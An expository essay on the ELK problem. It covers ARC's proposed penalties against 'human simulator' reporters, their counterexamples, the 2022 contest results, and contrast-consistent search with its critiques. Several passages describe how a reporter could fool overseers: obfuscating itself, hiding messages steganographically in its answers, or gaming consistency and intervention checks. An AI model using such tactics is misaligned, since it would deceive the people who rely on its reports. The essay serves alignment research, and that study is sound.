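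A reporter could even predict the teacher's answer and then choose, for each scene, a dictionary that makes that answer true. If the teacher is consistent, such a dictionary always exists in principle, because Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has an interpretation that makes them all true. This reporter would still be a human simulator, even though it supplies a dictionary. Requiring one fixed dictionary for every scene would exclude this reporter, but would not exclude the dictionary that uses *b* and *d*.

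Developers could also require the dictionary to preserve how the variables depend on one another. If people think the diamond causes the picture, and *a* influences *b* in the predictor, the dictionary should match the diamond to *a* and the picture to *b*. This helps, but structure alone doesn't determine what a model represents. An unlabeled diagram of small bodies circling a large one could show the solar system or an early model of the atom.

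When a variable's structure doesn't settle what it refers to, its history may help. "Neptune" refers to the planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in the 1840s and later speakers learned it from earlier ones. Developers could similarly watch the predictor during training, note when a variable appears and which scenes produced it, and keep track of its label as the network grows. They could also train the reporter on the readings of interpretability experts instead of the answers of people watching the video. An expert who misreads a variable would pass the error on, as an owner who misreads a video does, but the expert has at least looked at the predictor.

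### Whether there are beliefs to translate

All of this assumes that the predictor holds something like beliefs. Some researchers doubt that language models do, arguing that a model that only predicts sequences doesn't really know anything. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) reply in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that this confuses a system's goal with how it reaches that goal. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, yet people track the truth in some domains because it is useful. By the same reasoning, a predictor trained only on footage might keep track of robbers because robbers affect the footage.

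Herrmann and Levinstein want to look for beliefs inside the model because the usual ways of measuring beliefs from outside fail for language models. A questioner can pay a person for forecasts using the Brier score, which gives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars for a stated probability x if the event happens and 1 − x² if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the chance is 30% expects 79 cents for saying 30% and 75 cents for saying 50%, so they earn more by answering honestly. A language model can't collect the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein could also argue in 2024 that language models gave little evidence through behavior, though this is less true of the agents people now build from them. However, researchers can read every activation in a model, change one and watch what happens to the output.

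"Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs" proposes four criteria for a belief-like representation. It should be accurate on matters where the model can be expected to do well, and coherent, so that it doesn't mark a sentence and its negation both as true. It should work uniformly across subjects, and the model should use it to produce its output. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

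A representation of what *people* believe could do well on most of these standards, because people are right about most everyday matters, have fairly coherent beliefs, and hold opinions on all sorts of subjects. Whether a model uses that representation depends on its task. A language model predicts text that people wrote, so relying on their beliefs should help it. A model that predicts camera footage has to represent where the robber is, but it doesn't have to represent what the owner believes unless the owner affects the footage. So in the vault, use is the standard most likely to separate what the translator reads from what the simulator reads.

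Researchers would test whether a reporter is a direct translator by altering the predictor's representation and checking whether the forecast changes. This test doesn't work when the stone on the pedestal is a perfect glass copy of the diamond, because switching the variable that represents the stone from glass to diamond should leave the forecast video the same. Researchers could show that the predictor uses this variable in ordinary scenes, but they would have to assume that it means the same thing in this one.

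Herrmann and Levinstein also want the representation to be useful to the people who measure it. They would not count something that played the role of belief inside the model if people couldn't easily interpret or measure it. That makes sense for a guide to measurement, but for ELK it excludes the hardest case, a predictor that tracks the theft perfectly in a form nobody can read.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) makes the target more precise. Interpretability researchers often look for concepts, but a network in which "kill" and "humans" are active might represent "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Identifying the whole proposition isn't enough either, because the system might believe it, have it as a goal or merely suppose it for the sake of argument. In the vault, the search runs the predictor on thousands of plans that nobody will carry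 out, so most of what the predictor computes about robberies is a supposition about what *would* happen. A translator that finds "diamond gone" therefore has to report which plan it belongs to.

Chalmers also separates currently active attitudes, which a network would encode in its activations, from inactive ones, which it would store in its weights. A sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France is inactive. A reporter that reads only activations could miss a fact about transistors that the predictor learned but didn't use for this plan. That omission would not be a clear failure by ARC's signs, which require the knowledge to have helped with the forecast in question.

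Chalmers avoids the question of whether an AI has a mind by talking about "generalized" attitudes. Even a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and aims for 70. ARC needs no more, because its signs of latent knowledge require only a feature that tracks something and affects what the system does. Doubts about machine minds therefore do little to weaken ELK.

ELK is a harder problem if the facts about a network don't determine what its states mean. Chalmers connects this to "radical interpretation", a program from the 1970s for working out from scratch what a person believes. Donald Davidson allowed the interpreter only the person's behavior. David Lewis gave the interpreter every physical fact about a man named Karl, from which to work out his beliefs, desires and meanings. A teacher who only scores a reporter's answers is close to Davidson's interpreter. A researcher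 with the predictor's weights is closer to Lewis's, but still needs a rule for getting from the physical facts to the beliefs. Chalmers accepts that familiar categories such as belief may need refining before they explain AI systems well, in which case "did it know?" may not always have a yes-or-no answer.

### Telling two reporters apart

A person might be able to recognize a direct translator without being able to define one. In the comments on the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) prize results, an entrant asked whether anyone had proposed training several reporters and then inspecting them to pick out the good one. Someone, apparently from ARC, replied that "we'd basically declare victory if a human could look at 2 reporters" and tell which was the direct translator, but that the difficulty is how the person would tell. Without a clever new idea, the person would have to rely on the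 existing proposals, each of which has a counterexample.

The remark assumes that one of the two reporters is a translator, and a test can be much less reliable without that assumption. Suppose a test always passes translators and wrongly passes 1% of simulators. Given one of each, it passes only the translator 99% of the time and otherwise passes both. But if training produces one translator in every 1,000 reporters, the test passes that translator and about ten simulators, so a reporter that passes has only about a 9% chance of being the translator.

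The entrant proposed running many reporters on complicated inputs and looking for outliers, on the theory that translators are rarer than simulators and answer differently. The reply was that there are exponentially many ways to alter a simulator so that it behaves differently outside the training data. Translators would then be one small group among a great many, with nothing to distinguish them.

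Another participant pointed out that a precise enough test could also serve as a regularizer, so choosing between reporters after training is nearly the same as training toward the right one. A third disagreed, because feedback during training might reward a reporter for being deceptive. Both points seem right. A written test can be used either way, but training against it searches for any reporter that passes, including bad ones, while using it to choose between two finished reporters involves much less search.

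Inspecting a reporter's internals may not show whether it is a direct translator or a human simulator. A person might look for a model of human beliefs, which a simulator needs. But the Alignment Research Center describes a deliberately obfuscated simulator, a more complicated version that nobody can easily adapt to predict people. Many researchers think it plausible that cryptography allows an extreme form of this, in which people can run a program but can't use it in any other way. If simulating is much simpler than translating, even the obfuscated simulator may be simpler than the translator.

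One commenter found this implausible in practice and cited a 2017 implementation that took 23.5 minutes and 11.6 gigabytes to obfuscate a function that only checks whether all 32 inputs are on. The commenter also argued that the rest of a network has to be able to read its activations, so another network could learn to read them too. The respondent agreed that gradient descent could probably learn to use an obfuscated reporter, but did not accept that this would rescue the proposals. The respondent cited the cryptography only as evidence about the limiting case, since large networks are already hard to read without being trained to be.

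The most direct way to compare the two reporters is to find a scene where they disagree. If one reports a theft and the other doesn't, somebody who knows what happened can say which is right. But this is ordinary evaluation, and it works only where people didn't need the reporter. For the scenes that matter, a person would have to judge the reporters by how they reached their answers. Real reporters may also translate some of the predictor's knowledge and simulate a person for the rest, so the better reporter in one scene could be the worse one in another.

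The owner may not need to know which reporter is the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a flag from any reporter in a varied set should count against a plan, in which case one translator in the set may be enough. The Alignment Research Center thinks getting even one would capture most of the value. But reporters may also flag good plans. If each of 20 reporters flagged 5% of good plans, independently of the others, an owner who rejected every flagged plan would lose about 64% of the good ones. To keep more, the owner would have to decide which flags to trust.

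## Penalizing the human simulator by how it works

A set of reporters protects the owner only if at least one is a direct translator, and training on correct labels does not favor direct translators. Christiano and colleagues therefore look for a way to penalize reporters based on how they compute their answers. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, an essay encouraging people to enter ARC's 2022 competition, contrasts calculating what happened with inferring how a particular observer perceives it. A training method might exploit this difference even when both processes give the same answers.

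The Alignment Research Center made a similar point in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced its competition. The center suspected that better data would not be enough and that a solution would have to "open up the black box", meaning that the training loss should depend on the model's structure as well as its answers.

Training would then minimize the loss on the reporter's answers plus the penalty multiplied by λ, a number that the designers choose. If the labels are perfect, the two reporters have the same loss on their answers, so training favors the one with the smaller penalty for any positive λ. The size of λ matters only when the labels contain predictable errors. People still have to choose the penalty by guessing which features of a computation are associated with honesty. The breaker then tries to describe a predictor for which the guess is wrong.

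### Complexity

A human simulator must contain a person's whole model of the vault, including how diamonds, robbers and alarms affect one another, and a procedure for reasoning with that model. A direct translator needs only a rule for finding each human concept among the predictor's variables. A penalty on complexity should therefore favor the translator. Developers already use penalties of roughly this kind, such as weight decay, which keeps a network's parameters small.

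Designers could widen the gap between the translator and the simulator by training a reporter to answer just one kind of question, such as where the diamonds are. The translator would then need rules for only a few concepts, while the simulator would still need the rest of the human model to interpret the video. Even one trustworthy narrow reporter would be useful, because designers could require a general reporter to agree with it.

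The counterexample from Christiano and colleagues is a very large predictor. The simulator's length doesn't grow with the predictor, but the translator's rules may, like the dictionary of cell patterns in the Game of Life. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the simulator takes 1,000,000 bits to write down and the translator takes 5 bits for each node in the predictor's network. With 50,000 nodes, the translator takes only 250,000 bits, so a penalty on length favors it. The two are equally long at 200,000 nodes, and with 1,000,000 nodes the translator takes 5,000,000 bits, so the penalty favors the simulator. If a narrow translator needs only half a bit per node, it is as long as the simulator at 2,000,000 nodes.

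The translator could get this long if many levels of description separate the two models. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that works with low-level physics and a question about how many people are in the room. Rigid bodies, molecules, atoms and fields might each add another layer of rules. They concede that the example is unrealistic and that the translator can't grow forever, since the physical world has finite complexity. But the penalty fails once the translator is longer than the human model.

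In this strategy, people only provide the labels and choose the penalty. In choosing it, they assume that honest answers come from the shorter computation. Checking this assumption for a real predictor would require knowing how long the translator is, which is hard to find out without having one.

### Computation time

A simulator has to do inference in the human model to answer even a simple question, whereas a translator might be able to look up the answer. Designers could therefore penalize reporters for the time they take. This penalty also seems to fail when the predictor is large. If a predictor had 10 trillion nodes and an answer depended on 1% of them, the translator would have to examine 100 billion nodes.

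The objection is weaker here because the simulator's work can also grow. In the theft that exploits one of 100 software vulnerabilities, a translator can reuse the predictor's work in identifying which one, while a simulator that starts from the footage and the actions has to repeat the search. If stronger predictors solve harder problems of this kind, the translator may keep its advantage even as the predictor grows.

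The penalty works only if the training scenes require the simulator to do hard inference. An encrypted message is too hard, because the predictor probably can't decode it either and neither reporter gains anything. Designers need questions that take a long time to answer from the video but whose answers the predictor has already computed to make its predictions. In the counterexample from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the people asking questions can't think of any. ARC says the algorithm's designers might still find a trick for generating them. It considers this case much more hopeful than its other counterexamples and leaves it unresolved.

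The translator might not have to be the fastest reporter. If the fastest one translates some variables and takes shortcuts for the rest, training has at least discovered how to translate. Christiano and colleagues suggest putting a person with AI assistants in the reporter's place and searching for the information that helps this person score well under the penalty. That information should include the translation. The person would then have to separate the translation from the shortcuts and use only the translation to answer honestly. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible, but less than 50% likely, that better penalties would force bad reporters to rely on translation.

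### Variables that the predictor computes late

The predictor forecasts the video after computing what happens in the vault. A reporter that depends on that forecast to answer a question about the diamond seems suspicious. Designers could let the reporter choose which of the predictor's activations to read, then penalize it according to the total computation needed to produce them. They would also have to penalize the reporter's own computation. Otherwise, the reporter could read only the inputs and redo the predictor's work without penalty.

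Suppose the predictor simulates ten minutes in the vault, and each minute takes one unit of computation. A robber tampers with the camera and takes the diamond in minute 2, but the fake screen he put up rips in minute 9 and reveals the theft on video. A translator can report the theft after two units. A simulator needs nine, because it must compute whether people will find out, and that depends on the screen ripping in minute 9.

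In the counterexample, the robber tampers with the camera in minute 1 so that it will always show a safe diamond. He will take the diamond in minute 5 only if he can do so undetected. After one unit of computation, the predictor has determined that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether he will steal it. A reporter could save time by answering "safe" as soon as it finds either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. Because people's beliefs are correct in the training scenes, training will favor this rule if it saves time on even some of them. The reporter will then also answer "safe" when the robber steals the diamond.

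If a predictor simulates everything in order, working out what happened might seem to take less computation than working out what people will believe. But a predictor need not work out facts in the order in which they occur. The designers' suspicion of reading the forecast therefore doesn't apply to every way of predicting what people will believe.

### Reporters that fit only one predictor

A translator works like a dictionary for one predictor. It might detect a diamond by checking whether the 38th and 187th nodes are equal, and it would give gibberish if someone rearranged the nodes. A simulator reads only the nodes that represent the video and the actions, so it would work with many other predictors. Christiano and colleagues propose penalizing a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works well with.

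This penalty is used because a translator's rules also describe the predictor. In an invented example, the predictor takes 3,000,000 bits to write down, the translator 2,000,000 and the simulator 1,000,000. Written separately, the predictor and translator take 5,000,000 bits, and the predictor and simulator take 4,000,000. But if the translator and the human model already determine 1,500,000 bits of the predictor, those bits don't have to be written again. The predictor and translator then take 3,500,000 bits, so the penalty favors the translator.

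Nobody can count all the predictors that fit a reporter, so the proposed algorithm searches for a simpler predictor that fits it. A predictor fits if people find the reporter's answers plausible given the video that the predictor forecasts. The penalty therefore depends on human judgments of plausibility. Those judgments would also have to cover how events depend on one another. Otherwise the simplest fitting predictor would forecast that nothing interesting ever happens.

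A reporter can pass by memorizing what its predictor looks like. Before each answer, it checks a random part of the predictor. If the predictor is the expected one, the reporter simulates a person, and otherwise it answers nonsensically. This reporter works with only one predictor, so it gets full credit. Memorizing a complicated predictor would take as many bits as the trick saves, but some huge predictors have short descriptions, such as a physical simulation that applies the same few laws to every atom. If the description took 100,000 bits, the reporter would take about 1,100,000 in total, while a translator for the same predictor could take many millions.

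Christiano and colleagues point out that a good predictor also needs to know the starting conditions, including a great deal about how the people in the room think, and that a description of all this can't be short. They doubt that this makes the penalty work, because a simulator describes the human part of the predictor as well as a translator does, but they don't consider the question completely settled.

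### Checks across many scenes

All these penalties apply to the reporter's workings one scene at a time. People could also run the same predictor on many scenes and compare the reporter's answers for odd patterns. If two scenes have nearly identical actions and the reporter describes tampering only in the one where people can see it, that suggests the reporter is a human simulator.

This comparison requires a visible counterpart to the hidden tampering, but the plan with the power-cutting device that the Alignment Research Center describes has none.

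Christiano and colleagues give a subtler example. A robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops him. Across a set of scenes, the vault stops him 1% of the time. In another 1%, it tampers with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. Some action sequences include an innocuous-looking step, such as repeatedly reading the same memory location, that helps corrupt the camera. When that step is present, the predictor assigns a 49% probability to tampering and predicts that the diamond will look safe about half the time. People can notice the step but don't know what it does, so they still put the chance of tampering at 1%.

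A simulator therefore forecasts a safe-looking diamond in half of these scenes. Each time, it reasons as a person would that the vault either stopped the robber or tampered with the sensors. These seemed equally likely beforehand, so it splits the 50% evenly and reports each with an overall probability of about 25%. It almost never reports both in the same scene, because either one is enough to explain the video.

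| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | Under 1% | About 6% |
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | About 0.5% | About 0.5% |

The simulator's answers make the two events look like alternatives, even though they are unrelated in the predictor's model. In a real vault they might be linked, perhaps because the vault has the resources for only one of them, but the simulator's answers would still exaggerate the link. Penalizing this pattern would favor the translator.

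This approach requires much more human work than a penalty on length or speed. In Christiano and colleagues' sample code, a person is given a quantity described in ordinary language, its possible values and a proposed probability for each, and scores how implausible those probabilities are. Someone also has to choose which quantities to test. In the example, they have to notice the step with the memory location, which Christiano and colleagues say might take a lot of work.

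When judges compare answers across scenes, a simulator faces the same kind of problem as suspects whom the police question separately. A reporter answering about one scene doesn't know which other scenes the judges will compare with it, and there are too many possible combinations to prepare for. Honest answers might then be the easiest way to stay consistent. Computer scientists have similarly proved that a weak checker can verify many more claims by questioning several provers who can't communicate.

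A reporter could still learn to look consistent under the checks people can apply. It could start with a simulator's answers, find a pair of events whose link would seem suspicious, and adjust its answers to push the link the other way without changing the forecast video. It would repeat this until the answers passed. It could even look more consistent than the translator, whose true answers might clash with mistaken human expectations. Christiano and colleagues have very little idea whether this problem is fatal to the approach.

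They expect some such strategy to exist, because otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. People usually choose between consistent stories using further preferences, such as a preference for simple explanations that have worked before. The strategy would also have to use little computation. To adjust the answers in the right direction, the reporter needs information about how the predictor's expectations differ from people's, and running a huge predictor many times to get it would be slow. But a model only slightly better than the human one might reveal the same mistakes. If this model is twice the size of the human model and the predictor is a trillion times its size, the reporter could run the smaller model thousands of times with little computation compared with translation.

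Christiano and colleagues call this argument far from watertight. They think there may be a consistency check that makes honesty much easier than cheating, but nobody has described one.

Consistency could also help shorten the translator. A reporter might not need the full rule for recognizing diamonds in a predictor that reasons about quarks. It could record that diamond is a rare arrangement of quarks that is hard, sparkly and found in the earth's mantle, and let the computer search for an arrangement that fits. A few such facts might be enough to pick out diamond, and the rest of what people know about diamonds would then serve as a test. It is hard to describe the search in a way that excludes the human simulator, which also fits everything people know about diamonds. Christiano and colleagues would let machine learning look for such a description, but they aren't sure one exists.

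### The 2022 competition

In the competition, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered $5,000 to $50,000 for any strategy that survived all the counterexamples it had already described. Anyone proposing a regularizer was supposed to work out at least one case with all the difficult features in which the regularizer favored the translator. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the first round drew 30 proposals from 25 people and that ARC awarded $70,000, including $20,000 for a proposal from Sam Marks.

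The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, totaling $274,000. Nobody won the top prize of $50,000. ARC gave a prize when it needed a new assumption about the world to defeat a proposal, and it found such an assumption for each of the main families. Most entries explored ideas that ARC had already considered. The ideas may be natural ones, or entrants may have arrived at them because they had all read the same description of the problem.

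One popular idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary, because a translator can give different answers about two worlds with identical videos. But a reporter can earn this reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers. It randomly picks a world that a person would consider possible after seeing the video, weighted by how likely the person would find it, and describes that world. Its answers then vary for reasons unrelated to what happened to the diamond.

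Others proposed to detect the simulator by looking for the model of a person inside it. An additional network could try to predict human behavior from the reporter's activations, or designers could measure how much they must alter the reporter before it predicts people well. Both tests would need data on people beyond the training labels, such as how people answer when they are unsure. The tests fail if the simulator is deliberately obfuscated so that nobody can easily adapt it to predict people. Obfuscation also makes a reporter that memorizes its predictor hard to adapt to other predictors.

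### Answers that another AI can use

The largest family of prizewinning proposals tried to make honest answers useful to another AI. For instance, a second model might guess the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers, and the reporter would be rewarded when the guess was correct. In the version from Krakovna, Varma and Kumar, the predictor itself has to forecast from the reporter's output. A human simulator discards more of what the predictor knows than a translator does, because the translator is assumed to keep everything that human concepts can express. In scenes that require superhuman understanding, forecasts based on a simulator's answers should therefore be worse than forecasts based on a translator's.

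The problem is steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside something innocent. The reporter could encode information in its phrasing or in its answers to questions that people can't settle. A reporter that answers 20 yes-or-no questions according to a private code can send 20 bits, because there are 2²⁰ ways to answer them. Honest answers send fewer unless each one is as unpredictable as a coin toss. According to the Alignment Research Center, such channels are essentially always available.

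Prize-winning proposals blocked the obvious ways for a reporter to hide a message in its answers by removing variation in phrasing, restricting the possible answers, and requiring answers to be consistent with one another. But a reporter could still encode a message in its choice of which of many consistent worlds to describe, for example through what it says about the dark side of the moon. Designers can avoid irrelevant questions like that, but they still have to ask whether anyone tampered with the sensors, because that is what the owner cares about most. If people can't tell from the video, the reporter can use its answer as part of the code. ARC isn't sure that encoding messages this way is computationally feasible in general, so it treats that possibility as an extra pessimistic assumption.

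Rewarding the reporter for being useful to a *person* makes the problem worse. A human simulator already accounts for the whole forecast video and describes a world that works as people expect, so its answers help people predict the video better than true answers would.

Another entry would train the predictor to delegate part of its thinking to an AI that reasons with the human model. An honest description might save the predictor some work, but a simulator's would save none, since the predictor would have to compute the whole video before producing it. However, the predictor could get even more help by describing an imaginary computer in the corner of the room that runs whatever calculation the predictor needs and whose output affects what happens next. The AI would then do the calculation while reasoning about a room that doesn't exist.

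These proposals need people to supply labels and decide which answers are consistent enough. The delegation scheme also needs an accurate imitation of human reasoning. Rewarding usefulness doesn't require human judgment, but it rewards any private language that works.

### Continuity and compression

Sam Marks proposed requiring the reporter to be continuous. Suppose a robber puts a screen showing a false picture in front of the camera. His first attempt takes one second, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before. If the camera records 300 frames a second, the ninth attempt, at about 4 milliseconds, shows up on the video, but the tenth, at about 2 milliseconds, can fit between two frames. The translator gives almost the same answer for both attempts. The simulator reports a theft nine times, then suddenly reports that the diamond is safe, so a penalty on sudden changes would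 count against it.

To apply this penalty, designers need to measure how similar two scenes are. The obvious measure, the distance between the predictor's activations, may not track differences in meaning. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" changes the activations only slightly but reverses the meaning, so its translator would have to be highly discontinuous.

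Restricting the test to quantities that people expect to change gradually, such as the positions of objects, doesn't solve the problem either. A ball that rolls slightly faster may clear a ridge instead of rolling back, and end up in a very different place. The Alignment Research Center has not found a definition of continuity under which the translator reliably does better.

Some entrants wanted to limit how much of the predictor the reporter can read. If the reporter chooses which activations to read, it can choose the few that determine what people will believe. If designers fix the choice in advance, the translator may be unable to answer. For example, a predictor might store facts in the order it inferred them, so nobody could know beforehand where the fact about the diamond would be.

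Designers could also give different reporters random samples of activations and hope that some samples allow translation but not simulation. However, if a reporter can simulate a person from any 5% of the activations and needs 40% to translate, every sample that allows translation also allows simulation.

In a more ambitious version, another model compresses the predictor's state before the reporter receives it. The compressed state should contain enough to answer a list of questions but not enough to reconstruct the video. A human simulator would then have trouble predicting what people will believe, because it couldn't reconstruct what they will see.

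However, the compressing model could simulate a person itself. It could work out how probable a person would consider each set of answers and give shorter codes to the likelier sets. If four sets have probabilities of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5%, codes of one, two, three and three bits average 1.75 bits, compared with two bits for codes of equal length. This compression removes everything about the vault that means nothing to people, and it preserves their mistakes. No compression that supports honest translation could be as short.

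Doing this exactly could require listing every possible world, so a real model might not manage it. ARC expects the best practical compressor to translate in some places and imitate people in others. That makes compression one of the more promising penalties, but a reporter that is honest only about some things would be hard for the owner to use.

### Interventions on the predictor

Abram Demski's proposal tests a reporter by changing the predictor's state. A person picks a hypothetical, such as the diamond having fallen off the pedestal. The algorithm finds the smallest change that makes the reporter say this happened, then recomputes everything that depends on the change. The person asks the reporter further questions and judges whether its answers are plausible. If the reporter reads the predictor's actual variable for the diamond, changing it should also change the camera image, the alarm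 and anything else that depends on the diamond.

This is simplest when each answer depends on a few fixed variables, but that isn't always the case. When an answer depends on scattered variables, a bad reporter can set aside one part of the predictor's computation as a signal. As long as the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a person. If the signal has been altered, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded description of the hypothetical and answers as a person would if told to imagine it. The algorithm will change the signal because a small change there is easier to make than a realistic change to the vault. The person then finds the answers plausible because they come from a model of what people find plausible.

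This counterexample from the Alignment Research Center is especially damaging because the test relies on people to choose the hypotheticals and judge the results. A reporter that models people well enough can therefore pass without representing the vault.

### Chains of reporters

Developers could train a series of predictors, each slightly more complex than the last, with a reporter for each, so that they never have to translate a large, strange predictor all at once. The penalty would apply to the change from one reporter to the next. For a simple early predictor, the translator may be the simplest reporter. If updating that translator for the next predictor takes 10,000 bits and replacing it with a human simulator takes 1,000,000, the reporters should stay honest. Many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a system that is honest early in training will stay honest because doing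 so takes only small updates.

The chain can break when a predictor acquires a completely new way of forecasting, for example when one that worked with gliders begins to reason about cells. At first the predictor may give the new method only 1% of the weight in its forecasts, so its behavior changes gradually. But the reporter has to start translating a new kind of knowledge, and a partial translation may not be possible. If translating cells takes 5,000,000 bits and simulating a person takes 1,000,000, training will add a simulator for cells and keep the translator for gliders.

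The resulting reporter would be honest about facts that the predictor stores in the old way and imitate people about the rest. As the new method took over, honest answers would become rarer, although the reporter would still correctly answer questions that people can check. People would still have to provide the labels and choose how far apart the predictors should be, and nobody knows in advance where a new method will appear.

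### Training many reporters

No single penalty works in every possible world, but different penalties fail in different worlds. This supports the advice from Christiano and colleagues to train many reporters, here with different penalties, and to treat a plan as problematic if any one of the reporters reports tampering, even if most do not.

Some contest entrants suggested the opposite policy, which is to keep the reporters that agree with most of the others. The Alignment Research Center objects that this helps only if the set already includes translators. If training tends to produce simulators, they will agree with one another and the policy will discard any translator.

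Christiano and colleagues also suggest varying the reporters' architectures and training algorithms. One group of reporters could be penalized for being slow and have to recompute any of the predictor's variables they use. Others could be penalized for complexity, slowness and the number of predictors they fit, with complexity and speed weighted differently across reporters. Because no single reporter has to be right, designers can try a penalty even if it might favor the simulator in one reporter.

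Christiano and colleagues would also vary the labels, since different labelers make different mistakes. Some reporters could train on a small set of extremely careful labels, and others on scenes that are as hard as possible for a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues have no reliable method for producing hard scenes or consistency checks, and would ask highly skilled people to invent them case by case. They would also keep some data from the predictor so that it can't be sure what the human evaluators can detect.

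Whether the rule about alarms is reliable depends on how the reporters came to differ. If designers reward a reporter for raising alarms or simply for disagreeing with the others, its warnings are no longer evidence that it has detected a problem. Designers should also test the reporters before relying on them, for instance by training some on deliberately weak labels and comparing their answers with those of better-informed judges.

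With all these measures, Christiano and colleagues think the approach could plausibly work in practice for straightforward predictors. They expect it to almost certainly fail for models large enough to run optimization internally, which might develop knowledge of their own that a reporter trained from outside doesn't reach.

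## Searching for truth without human labels

A penalty on the human simulator only helps choose among reporters that already match people's labels. Another line of research tries to do without the labels by using relationships among true statements. A statement and its denial can't both be true, and knowing some truths helps predict others. If few other features of a network follow this pattern, searching for it could find what a model represents as true, even on questions nobody can answer. ARC's consistency checks use a similar idea, but they need people to judge how plausible the answers are.

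### Pairs of opposite answers

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced one such method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They take yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and write each one twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". They then run a language model on both versions and record its activations at the end of the text.

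One version ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. The researchers are interested only in the second difference, so they average the activations of all the "Yes" versions and subtract that average from each of them, then do the same for the "No" versions.

In an invented example, a single activation equals 10 for a text that ends in "Yes" and 0 for one that ends in "No", plus 1 if the text is true. The correct answer to half of the questions is yes. The "Yes" texts then have values of 11 or 10, averaging 10.5, and the "No" texts have values of 1 or 0, averaging 0.5. Subtracting each group's average leaves +0.5 for every true text and −0.5 for every false one, whichever word it ends in.

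A linear probe then turns the activations into probabilities: p(yes) that the "Yes" version is true, and p(no) that the "No" version is true. Training adjusts the probe to minimize the following loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first term enforces consistency by penalizing the probe when the two probabilities don't add up to 1, but alone it would let the probe answer 0.5 to everything. The second term rewards confidence and is small only if at least one of the two versions gets a probability near 0. Without the first term, the probe could give both versions a probability near 0.

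| p(yes) | p(no) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the question about cats, the last row is the wrong answer, and it scores as well as the right one.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, which ranged from movie reviews to common-sense reasoning. They left one model out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS answered 71.2% of the questions correctly. Asking the models directly gave 62.8%, or 67.2% after the researchers shifted the threshold so that half the answers came out each way. A probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between direct questioning with the shifted threshold and the trained probe.

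For ELK, the gain of four points matters less than the results when Burns and colleagues tried to mislead the models. They put a series of absurd answers before each question, including one that placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. Most models were barely affected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9% when it was asked directly, while the accuracy of CCS on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seems to have known answers it did not report. However, Burns and colleagues caution that a series of correct answers had much the same effect, so the prefix may have confused the model simply because it was unusual.

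The researchers trained the probe without the correct answers, but the method still depended on several of their decisions. They chose the questions, wrote about nine prompts for each dataset, and balanced the datasets so that each answer was right half of the time. They also had to decide which group of answers was the true one, because the loss is the same either way. In the experiments, they computed the accuracy of both labelings and kept the higher one, which requires the correct answers.

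Burns and colleagues describe a way to tell which of a probe's two groups of statements is true without human labels. Suppose the probe puts "cats are mammals" in one group and "cats are reptiles" in the other. One of the two is false, so "cats are mammals and cats are reptiles" is false too, and the group that contains it must be the false one. This works if the model represents such combinations and if the groups separate true statements from false ones.

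### A zero loss for an irrelevant word

We can expect the groups to separate truth from falsehood only if networks have few other features that satisfy the loss. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the loss gives no reason to believe this, because any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy it perfectly.

In one of their experiments, they asked whether movie reviews were positive or negative and added a random word to the end of each prompt, "Banana" for half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest. A probe could ignore the review and answer "positive" for "Shed" and "negative" for "Banana". For a review with "Shed", it would give the "positive" version a probability of 1 and the "negative" version a probability of 0. The consistency term would be [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0, and the confidence term would be 0² = 0. For a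 review with "Banana", the probabilities would be 0 and 1, so the consistency term would be [0 − (1 − 1)]² = 0, and the confidence term would also be 0.

The loss is therefore zero, the minimum, on every pair, even though the probe has learned nothing about movies. A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, but at 0.99 and 0.01 its loss is only 0.0001. The calculation doesn't depend on the word "Shed". For ten questions there are 1,024 ways to answer yes or no, and each has a probe with zero loss.

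A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Given any probe and another set of answers, flipping both probabilities on each question where they differ produces a new probe that gives the other answers at the same loss. The theorem uses a corrected version of the loss because the original slightly favors low probabilities. In the table above, the pair 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.05, while the flipped pair, 0.1 and 0.8, has a loss of 0.02.

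Farquhar and colleagues note that their theorems show that bad probes with a perfect score exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. If truth were by far the easiest such feature to find, CCS would still work in practice, but the loss would have little to do with its success. Two findings are consistent with this. A much simpler method takes the direction in which the paired activations differ most (their first principal component) and ignores consistency. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, it reached 70.1% accuracy, against 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues also found that the two methods give the same answers more often than their accuracies alone would explain.

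So the method's success depends on what is most prominent in the activations, and that can change with the data.

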